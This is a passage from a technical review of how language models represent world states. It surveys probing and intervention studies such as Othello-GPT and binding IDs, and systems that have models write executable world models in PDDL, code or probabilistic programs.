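A classifier trained only on wording can sometimes match a probe's accuracy. In an earlier study, probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B identified a user's age group with 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without using a language model, and it was also 98% accurate. The language model may still form a picture of its user, but the probes' accuracy on those conversations isn't evidence that it does. The evidence for other claims was much stronger. A probe trained to tell true from false statements about which number is larger also worked on statements about Spanish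 translations, with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% from wording alone.

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers intervene on the activations. They shift **h** until the probe's output changes from "key held" to "no key", let the model finish its computation from the altered vector, and check whether the door now stays shut in the model's continuation of the story. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. In a common variant, activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy some activations from one run into the other.

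### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network they trained on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are full but not who holds them.

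The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or even that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

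They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same probes on an untrained network, so training had added information that the probes could not supply themselves. But the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so the nonlinear probes may have computed part of the board themselves, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

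The intervention made that less likely. To change one disc, say from white to black, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations **x** at the latest move in small steps,

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*/∂**x**

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations and can restore the old disc. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were *N* legal moves, they took its top *N* predictions and counted every missing move and every wrong one. The average fell from 2.68 errors without an edit to 0.12 with it. Since each wrong move displaces a right one, 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

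The linear probes failed because they were trained to label squares as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, with up to 99.6% accuracy. Black and white alternate turns, so "black" means "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. Converting "mine" and "yours" into colours therefore takes an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. The network did not need to make this conversion, since the same rules apply to both players.

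With the right labels, an edit needs only one vector addition per layer. Adding the "mine" direction for a square makes the network treat the disc there as the player's own. The table compares these edits with the earlier ones.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient steps (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards that no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
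| Flip a disc, vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Garg's measure also supports the new labels. A linear decoder given where discs were placed, but not which ones flipped, gets about 80% of squares right using the "mine" and "yours" labels. The linear probe gets 98.6%, so *U* = (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or about 93%. The linear probe for black and white does worse than the placement-only decoder for those labels.

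Two later studies extended the result to other networks and games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers on mixtures of Othello-like games with different rules. Probes from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in another game nearly as well as that game's own probes. When two games differed only in the names of the squares, a single rotation of the activations turned one representation into the other. This is some evidence that the networks represent a board in general, rather than only the particular tokens that describe it.

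### One rule or many local ones?

Representing the board is different from representing the rules of Othello. A general flipping rule has variables: from any square, in any direction, flip the opposing discs up to the next disc of one's own. A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT found a neuron that follows a far narrower rule. When somebody has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule of thumb covers only those four squares and will sometimes be wrong, because it doesn't check whose discs they were. The objection is that Othello-GPT may be nothing more than a large collection of such rules, which together give the right answer most of the time. It would then be closer to the table of 48 transitions for the corridor than to the Python function.

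In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how far this description holds. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees, the network still chose legal moves, but removing the neurons badly damaged its performance.

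They also silenced the neurons for one pattern at a time, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal, and compared the effect with cases where a different pattern made the same square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its former value in 34% of the cases where the silenced pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of the others. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, evidently through some other mechanism in the network. "Many local rules" is a fair description of nearly half of that layer, but nobody has shown that it describes the rest.

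Othello-GPT's architecture gives us reason to expect something other than a neat rule. A program plays through the moves one at a time, starting each update from the board it has just computed. Othello-GPT can't do that because a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, layer by layer. Once a layer has finished computing the board after move 20, that same layer can't use the result for move 21. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a game, and the network has eight.

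Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, study this difficulty in a purer form. Their transformers read a series of shuffles of a few objects and give the arrangement after each one. The state after shuffles *a*₀ to *aₜ* is their product, *sₜ* = *a*₀*a*₁…*aₜ*. With five or more objects, the task is NC¹-complete, which means that any other state-tracking problem in a large family can be converted into it.

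Shuffles also allow a shortcut. Because (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃) gives the same result as applying the four in order, a network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish 64 shuffles in six rounds. With less computation, it could track only whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects. Othello moves probably don't combine as easily, because the discs that a move flips depend on the colours already there. In either case, a network can arrive at the correct state without applying *T* one step at a time, so a researcher who searches its layers for *T* may be looking for the wrong thing.

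In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap no opposing discs, and those made out of turn. A simpler detector, which measures only how much the activations change from one move to the next, scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information.

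### Tags that tie names to facts

Othello-GPT is a language model only in a technical sense, since its language has 60 words. Work on models of ordinary text starts with a smaller question that is closer to the argument about symbols, which is whether these models bind values to roles. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave short passages to the open-weight model LLaMA-30b. A passage might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model must link Bob to Thailand and Alice to France.

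They proposed that the model attaches a tag to each item, which they call a binding ID, and that members of a pair share a tag. In their formula, the activations for a name *e* and a country *a* in pair number *k* are

Γ*ₑ* = *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)  and  Γ*ₐ* = *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

where *f* and *g* encode what the item is, and *b* and *c* encode which pair it belongs to. If that is right, one can swap the tags and leave the items alone. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over hundreds of passages, added it to the activations for France, and subtracted it from those for Thailand. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok.

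After the swap, accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the tags of the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also carried over between tasks. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags.

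Plain addition is enough to attach the tags because a transformer keeps separate activations for every word, so Alice's tag doesn't get mixed up with Bob's. Smolensky's scheme instead multiplies each filler by its role before adding everything into a single vector. The tags still function as variables, since the same tag can join any name to any country.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits worked better in larger models. They also found one question-answering task that used another mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers ten tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, concludes that models also find an item by its position in the list. Unlike looking up a variable in a program, this becomes unreliable in the middle of a long context. The models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which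 uses the word that the item is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item.

### Who thinks the cup holds coffee?

Once a model has bound the facts of a passage, it needs a further mechanism to retrieve the right one when asked a question. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how a language model keeps track of entities before and after extra training on tasks such as mathematics. In both cases, much the same circuit, a group of components that work together, tracked the position of the correct entity. The extra training improved performance mainly by making the model better at using that position, and it did not create a new way of tracking entities.

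Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced such a mechanism from beginning to end in stories about two characters. Each character fills a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. They studied Llama-3-70B in most detail and repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. In their account, the model marks every character, object and drink as first or second. It stores the markers of the character and object alongside the drink, as an address. When the model is asked the question, it builds a matching pointer from the character and object named there, and attention uses the pointer to find the address.

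An experiment by Prakash and colleagues is especially persuasive. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, and its right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they copied a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the copied activations contained the answer itself. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Those activations contained a pointer to the *first drink*, which is beer in the original story. This answer is hard to explain unless the model has something like a variable, whose value depends on where it is used.

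If the story says that one character can see the other's actions, the model uses another lookup of the same kind to update what the observer knows. So it represents both the drinks and who knows about them, which is more than Othello-GPT has to do. But the stories are very simple, and Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases where the model answered correctly, so their experiments explain how it succeeds but not what goes wrong when it fails.

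### Variables that came from training

The closest match to the argument about variables is in Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied how Llama3-70B works out abstract rules. Take a series such as "dog cup dog, pen hat pen, key jar …", where the answer is "key". In their account, the model gets there in three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the components that move information between words:

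1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with a variable, according to its relations to the other words. Each group becomes A B A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern in the variables. After A B comes A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads look up what A stands for in the current group, and return "key".

This looks a lot like the operation over variables that Marcus said networks of the 1990s could not learn. Nobody built it into Llama3-70B, so it supports the representation claim and counts against the architecture claim. Yang and colleagues likewise suggest that neural networks' success at reasoning may depend on symbolic mechanisms that emerge inside them.

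*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports results from networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Whether symbolic mechanisms emerged did not depend on biases built into the architecture, but the variety of the training data mattered. Networks that saw few words and few rules first learned a statistical shortcut, and developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training. This is evidence against the view that transformers are half symbolic by design because attention already works like a lookup. It agrees with Lake and Baroni's result on made-up languages, where the choice of training puzzles made the difference. It also suggests why a model might use variables in one domain and shortcuts in another.

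### Reasoning models and frontier models

Models that reason at length before answering make this research harder, because part of the world model may be in the written steps and part in the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the activations that accompany a chain of thought in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching some of these activations into another run leads the model to the right answer, and a probe can predict which ones will do so. Patches from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control for this shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

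Latent reasoning models carry out their intermediate steps in activations instead of writing them down. Researchers had found patterns in these activations that looked like reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that such patterns also appear in similar models without the repeated latent steps, and even in untrained ones. It argues for measuring how the latent steps affect the answer, and finds that their influence varies a good deal. Hewitt and Liang gave the same warning in 2019 about an earlier kind of model.

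None of the experiments in this section used a frontier model of 2026. Othello-GPT and the MetaOthello networks are tiny, and the rest are open-weight models, mostly with between 2 and 72 billion weights. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024. Outside researchers usually can't study frontier models this way, because the methods need access to activations, which companies don't normally give for their best models. Binding IDs became clearer as models grew, which is a reason to expect similar mechanisms in larger systems, but these experiments don't show what GPT-6 Astra's activations contain when it plays an unfamiliar game.

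### What an edit leaves untested

An intervention tests only part of a world model. Suppose that a network first computes a state from its input and then computes its output from that state:

output = *F*(*G*(input))

Editing the state replaces the output of *G*, the step from moves to board, and tests whether *F*, the step from board to legal moves, responds correctly. Othello-GPT did very well on this test, even on boards that no legal game can reach, so *F* generalises beyond its training data. But the test does not evaluate *G*, because the edit bypasses it.

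*G* can be the weak part. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games. It was the weaker of their two versions, with an illegal top choice 5.17% of the time and a probe error that never fell below 9.4%, but it would have seemed fairly competent on games like those in its training. Cao and colleagues describe later behavioural tests by Keyon Vafa and others, in which a championship-trained network produced mostly invalid games once the testers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

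A successful edit also doesn't show that the network always relies on the edited state. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board, which suggests that it has a quicker method for crowded boards. Yet editing the board state in this half of the game still changes its moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. It appears to use both methods, and no one knows which it would follow if they gave different moves in a kind of position absent from its training.

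Even *F* may be wrong in cases that nobody tried. The faulty corridor function, the one without `and held`, is an example. If an agent in cell 2 is holding the key, and we edit its position to cell 3 and call `open`, the door opens as the edited state implies, so the intervention counts as a success. But the function will also open the door for an agent with no key.

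## How is an explicit world model joined to a language model?

A wrong rule is hard to correct inside a network's activations, but in a program the fix may be a single line. Many researchers therefore have a language model produce an external world model that other software can run. The designs differ in how much they leave to the language model. In the most modest, it only translates a description into a form that a planning program can use. More ambitious designs have it infer the rules of an environment from experience, or have it make predictions that rules then correct.

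### Translating for a planner

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard planning language. A description in PDDL has two parts. The domain gives the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The corridor's "open" action might look like this:

```
(:action open
  :parameters (?c)
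  :precondition (and (agent-in ?c) (door-at ?c) (holding-key))
  :effect (door-open))
```

The question mark makes `?c` a variable, so the rule covers a door in any cell. A classical planner then searches for a plan, and any plan it finds will work if the description is right.

In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues built in 2023, the language model only translates. A person writes the domain, the model translates one problem from English into PDDL, a planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back. Lin Guan and colleagues had the model write the domain as well, and used human feedback to correct it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of that work and a critic of the idea that language models can plan unaided, later proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes a whole plan and external checkers test it. Any faults they find go into the next prompt, and the process repeats until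 every checker accepts the plan or the budget runs out. If the model proposed "right, open" in the corridor, a checker with the rule above would reject the plan because the agent has no key. Only the checkers guarantee that a plan is valid, so someone still has to supply them with a correct world model.

Writing a correct domain is the hard part. *Text2World* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task. Reasoning models did best on it, but even the best showed limited ability, and those models are now old. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark's 103 domains to test how much feedback helps. Its system gives one language model several roles. A researcher searches the web for missing background knowledge, and a developer writes the world model. One tester then writes small checks of individual functions, while another tries actions in the simulated environment to find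 faults such as unreachable goals. The developer revises the world model in response.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. F1 is a score out of 100 that rises when a domain contains the right components and falls when it contains extra ones.

| Method | Domains that run | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.5% | 38.5 |
| Up to three corrections, guided by a validator | 78.2% | 60.1 |
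| Agent2World | 93.1% | 75.4 |

A domain that doesn't run appears to score zero. If so, the domains that did run averaged about 85 after a single attempt and 81 with Agent2World. That would mean the improvement came from getting more domains to run, not from making each one more accurate, although the additional domains were probably harder. Preconditions scored lowest, at 63.7, compared with 87.2 for the basic vocabulary of facts. A missing precondition can make a plan fail, as with the faulty corridor function.

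### Writing the environment as a program

A language model can also write the environment in an ordinary programming language and learn its rules from observation. WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, works in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts it with systems in which the language model simulates the world itself, since in WorldCoder the model builds a simulation for later use. Planning then needs no further calls to the language model, which makes it cheap. The basic loop is:

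```
record  = transitions seen so far
program = LLM(description, record)

repeat until the goal is reached:
    while program mispredicts some transition in record:
        program = LLM(description, program, that transition)
    plan = search(program, state, goal)
    for action in plan:
        predicted = program(state, action)
        observed  = environment(action)
        add (state, action, observed) to record
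        state = observed
        if observed != predicted: stop following the plan
```

Suppose the agent has watched one successful run through the corridor (left, take, right, right, open). The language model writes the faulty function from the first section, without `and held`. The function predicts all five recorded transitions correctly, because the only attempt to open the door came with the key in hand. In a new episode, the search finds a two-step plan and the agent tries it.

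| State | Action | Predicted next state | Observed next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, False, False) | right | (3, False, False) | (3, False, False) |
| (3, False, False) | open | (3, False, True) | (3, False, False) |

The second row is a counterexample. The loop adds it to the record and prompts the language model for a repair. The model compares it with the earlier success and restores `and held`. The new program fits all seven transitions. From cell 3, the search now returns the plan left, left, take, right, right, open, which opens the door.

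The model could have made a worse repair by adding an exception for the single state (3, False, False). That exception would also fit the record, and it would predict every reachable state in this corridor correctly, but it wouldn't apply to a second locked door because it isn't a rule about keys.

Real systems add a way to choose between candidate programs. WorldCoder keeps its candidates in a tree and uses a randomised rule to choose which one to improve next. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes GIF-MCTS, which searches over steps that generate code, improve it or fix bugs. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that WorldCoder can also adapt to a new environment by editing its old program.

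In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to ten two-player games, four of which they had invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and records of five matches of each game. It then wrote a program that computes the next state, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player can see. Software turned every recorded transition into a test, and Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or Gemini reached the limit of 500 calls. Unlike in the loop above, this happened before play began. During play, a search program simulated 1,000 continuations before choosing each move.

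The opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves and a search program given the game's true rules. The table covers the five games without hidden information, with 200 matches against each opponent.

| Game | Wins against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0 (200 draws) |
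| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125 |
| Small chess variant | 200 | 189 | 67 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one, and the software did not list the legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore show mainly that Gemini could not play legally under those conditions. The results for Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play. Even there, the program ran a thousand simulations per move, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of an explicit world model from that of search.

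In backgammon, the generated programs predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, but the agent won only 15 of 200 games against search with the true rules. This contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither planner clearly wins any of these games.

Games with hidden cards also need a function that proposes hidden states consistent with what the player has seen. Gemini wrote good functions for three of the five such games but failed at gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. After 500 calls, its gin rummy program still passed only 78% of the transition tests. The program beat Gemini because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of their games, but the program forfeited 94% of its games against search that used the true rules.

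Meta's CWM shares a name with these programs, but it is a neural language model with 32 billion weights, which Meta trained partly on step-by-step records of running Python programs. *Code World Model* explains that the purpose was to teach the network to simulate code and so to write it better. The network's model of what a program does is in its weights, and nobody can run or edit that model separately.

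### Programs with probabilities

One failed attempt was enough to refute the faulty corridor program, because in that world the same action in the same state always has the same result. Where results vary, a correct rule will sometimes appear to fail. Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed a design for such cases in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). A language model translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs. It turns general knowledge into definitions, observations into conditions that the choices must satisfy, and questions into queries. Inference software then computes the answer.

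Suppose that the agent has picked up one of two similar keys, and that the lock sticks, so even the right key works only 80% of the time. The agent tries the door and it stays shut. In a simple notation, the program is:

```
right_key = flip(0.5)
opens     = right_key and flip(0.8)
condition(not opens)
query(right_key)
```

The probability that it has the right key falls from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

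and after a second failure it would be 1/26. The agent can weigh another attempt against the walk to fetch the other key. The earlier loop would have treated the first failure as a counterexample and might have replaced a correct rule with a wrong one.

The language model chooses the structure but does none of this arithmetic. If it leaves out the possibility that locks can stick, the inference software will put the probability that the key is wrong at 100%. Aidan Curtis and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write probabilistic programs for planning with hidden facts. Lehrach and colleagues point out that this method assumes the learner can see those facts once an episode is over. When they removed that assumption from their own method, most of the functions for guessing hidden states became less accurate.

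### Rules that correct a model's predictions

The last design leaves prediction to the language model and adds rules to correct its errors. In *WALL-E* (2024), the model predicts what each action will do. The system compares these predictions with what happened, uses a language model to write rules that account for the errors, and removes rules that don't help. Because the model already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, a few rules are enough to improve its performance in Minecraft and in a simulated household. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) also extracts graphs of facts and of the objects in a scene, and turns the graphs and rules into code that checks the model's predictions.

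In both versions, the language model has to take account of text about the rules or about the outcome of a check, and a small model may ignore it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, avoid this by applying the rules directly to the model's probabilities. The language model gives each candidate next state *i* a probability *pᵢ*. Each rule *j* is a short Python function that gives the candidate a score *eᵢⱼ*, normally between −1 and 1, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The system chooses the candidate with the highest value of

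*p̃ᵢ* = *pᵢ* exp(γ Σ *wⱼeᵢⱼ*)

where *wⱼ* is the weight of the rule and

γ = 1 + max log *p* − min log *p*.

Suppose the agent tries the door without the key, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the door opening and 0.1 to it staying shut. A rule with weight 1 scores the first outcome −1 and the second 0. Here γ is 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2, so the value for the door opening falls to about 0.04, below the 0.1 for it staying shut, and the correct outcome ranks first. With γ fixed at 1, the value would have fallen only to 0.33, and the wrong outcome would still have ranked first. The formula for γ ensures that a single rule with weight 1 can override the model's prediction, however confident the model is. This is useful if the rule is right, but a wrong rule can override a correct prediction in the same way.

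GPT-5-mini wrote the rules from the model's errors on a development set. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, mostly on transitions that the rules did not cover, and looked for new rules to fix the remaining errors. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on multiple-choice questions about the next state. The environments involve science experiments, online shopping and crafting in Minecraft.

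| Environment | Model trained on all data | Model trained on selected data | Rules alone | Selected data and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 64.4% | 61.7% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| WebShop | 47.5% | 45.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| PlanCraft | 80.5% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 87.7% |

The combination did best in all three environments, using 35% to 60% of the training data. In WebShop the rules accounted for almost all of its performance. In ScienceWorld the rules and the small model complemented each other. Putting rules in the prompt there, as WALL-E does, gave 59.5%, slightly worse than having no rules. The small model with rules also did better than GPT-5-mini answering the questions directly, so it wasn't just copying the rule writer's answers. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the combination did best in two environments, but in PlanCraft it scored 88.4%, compared with 90.1% for training on all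 the data.

Choosing among prepared answers is easier than predicting freely. In a test without prepared answers, using the rules to look one step ahead raised a shopping agent's average reward from 0.28 to 0.33 over 100 sessions. Looking ahead without the rules did not help.

### A program that runs but describes the wrong situation

All these designs rely on checks, and the easiest ones test whether a program runs and is consistent. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini write text games as Python programs. With their full system, about 90% of the games ran, but GPT-4o judged fewer than 15% to be winnable. A program that reproduces recorded transitions has passed a harder test, but it may still get unrecorded ones wrong.

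Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a missing rule can cost. He used a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board with an additional rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A test that uses *N* random games misses a rule that shows up in a fraction *r* of them with probability

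(1 − *r*)*ᴺ*

which is 36% for this rule and 40 games. GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without the additional one and wrote 20 programs. Nine passed the test perfectly, and none of those nine had seen the missing rule in its sample. They then won 34.5% of their games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both sides had the true rules. When the description included the additional rule, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1%.

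Neither GPT-5.4-mini nor the full GPT-5.4 added the missing rule, even after seeing 54 real transitions that showed it at work and going through 12 rounds of repair. When the description stated the rule, the model encoded it at once. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules and don't infer them. Results from other games fit this view. When he withheld all the rules of three games, only programs for an enlarged tic-tac-toe passed the test, which he attributes to the model's recalling the game. But he limits the conclusion to the models and conditions he tested, and he attempted repair only on the chess variant. The conclusion may not hold more widely, since agents that play ARC-AGI-3 have to infer rules that nobody states. His point about testing is more general. The test should include positions that competent players reach but random players rarely do. In the corridor,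 the agent found its mistake because its own plan took it to the locked door without a key.

He could at least compare each program with a true game, but most descriptions of everyday situations have no such reference. The description of the corridor, for example, doesn't specify whether the key can be reused, and a program that makes it disappear after one use would still run without error.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 scenarios: ten toy environments to test the scoring, nine simple games, eleven situations with conflicting interests or scarce resources, and fourteen that depend on cultural norms. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned the last three groups into formal games with players, states, actions and probabilities. The researchers analysed 410 of the resulting world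 models, checking mechanical validity (whether the world model runs and is consistent) separately from faithfulness (whether it represents the situation described).

In the game scenarios, 134 of 135 world models were valid, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' version. The average structural F1 was 0.37 out of 1, after allowing for different names and orderings. An automatic checklist nevertheless passed every world model in these scenarios. The models mostly erred by adding elements. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's world models were valid, yet it had the lowest average score, 0.17. In one bidding game that permitted two bids, it used four, although the instructions ruled out invented bids, and its world model had 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five models instead left out expected elements.

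The structural score is harsh because it also penalises a world model for describing the same events in finer detail. Three of the ten handwritten toy examples scored below 0.8, although a good scoring system was meant to pass them. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning for the games, so the results probably understate what the best models can do. They did not plan with the world models, so nobody knows how many of the differences would have led to a bad decision. The invented bids are still a clear error, and running the program could not have revealed it.

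The cultural scenarios give a more worrying example, in which a robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the scenario was set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world with eight states, in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the location was "USA (Native American)", the same model wrote a chain of 16 states. The difference may be partly due to chance, since there was only one sample for each version and the models often gave different structures for identical prompts. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet had people judge whether such changes are justified. But details like these will affect the result of any safety check based on which outcomes an agent can reach, as in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI described earlier.

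### Noise, images and open-ended worlds

Explicit rules work best when a short list of facts describes the situation and actions have definite results. Agent2World's programs predicted 92% of transitions correctly in environments with a few discrete actions, but only 36% in those with continuous actions, such as choosing how much force to apply. Shopping sites and households are also difficult, because no one can list in advance everything that might matter.

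Several hybrids try to keep the benefits of rules without requiring the rules to cover everything. Zhao and colleagues describe PSALM as inferring PDDL-style actions from experience and falling back on a language model when the planner finds no plan. PoE-World, by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), replaces one large program with many small ones, each predicting part of what happens next. It raises each program's prediction to a power that reflects how reliable that program has been, then multiplies the results. A rule with occasional exceptions can therefore keep some influence, whereas a strict counterexample loop would have to rewrite it. Zhao and colleagues' reweighting formula works similarly, with the language model as one more source of evidence.

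Images are a further difficulty, since a program with a variable for the key's position can't use a picture until something finds the key in it. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this in two grid games, without a language model. People supplied complete rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", and yes-or-no labels for whole episodes, but they did not label the positions of objects in individual images. The network learned to recognise the objects because only correct readings of the images fit both the rules and the labels.

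The comparison system, LeWorldModel, learned the transition rule in a neural network. A probe could recover the objects almost perfectly from its representation of a single image, but its predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went. The researchers then changed a door so that it opened and closed at every step. The symbolic system solved 94.9% of the new problems without retraining, compared with 7.2% for LeWorldModel.

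That result overstates the symbolic system's advantage, because the researchers gave it the door's new rule, while LeWorldModel had only what it had learned about the old door. It does show how easily a system can adapt when its rules are separate from its perception and somebody knows the new rule. Andreoni and colleagues assume complete rules, definite outcomes and a full view of the world, and suggest adding learned components for whatever the rules leave out.

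## Do frontier models now write symbolic world models of their own?

In the designs above, researchers instruct a language model to write down a world model and usually specify its form. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote world models without being told to. While playing unfamiliar games, it recorded states, controls and plans in its own shorthand, and when it could run code, it wrote programs to model the games. Nearly all the public evidence for this comes from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and the value of that evidence depends on what a high score there requires.

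### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games that an in-house studio made for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's published prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to submit a move and that the model will see its whole reply again on the next turn. It includes no instruction to write rules, notes or a plan.

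The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that things fall and bounce and some pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and they don't use green to mean "go". The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, they looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

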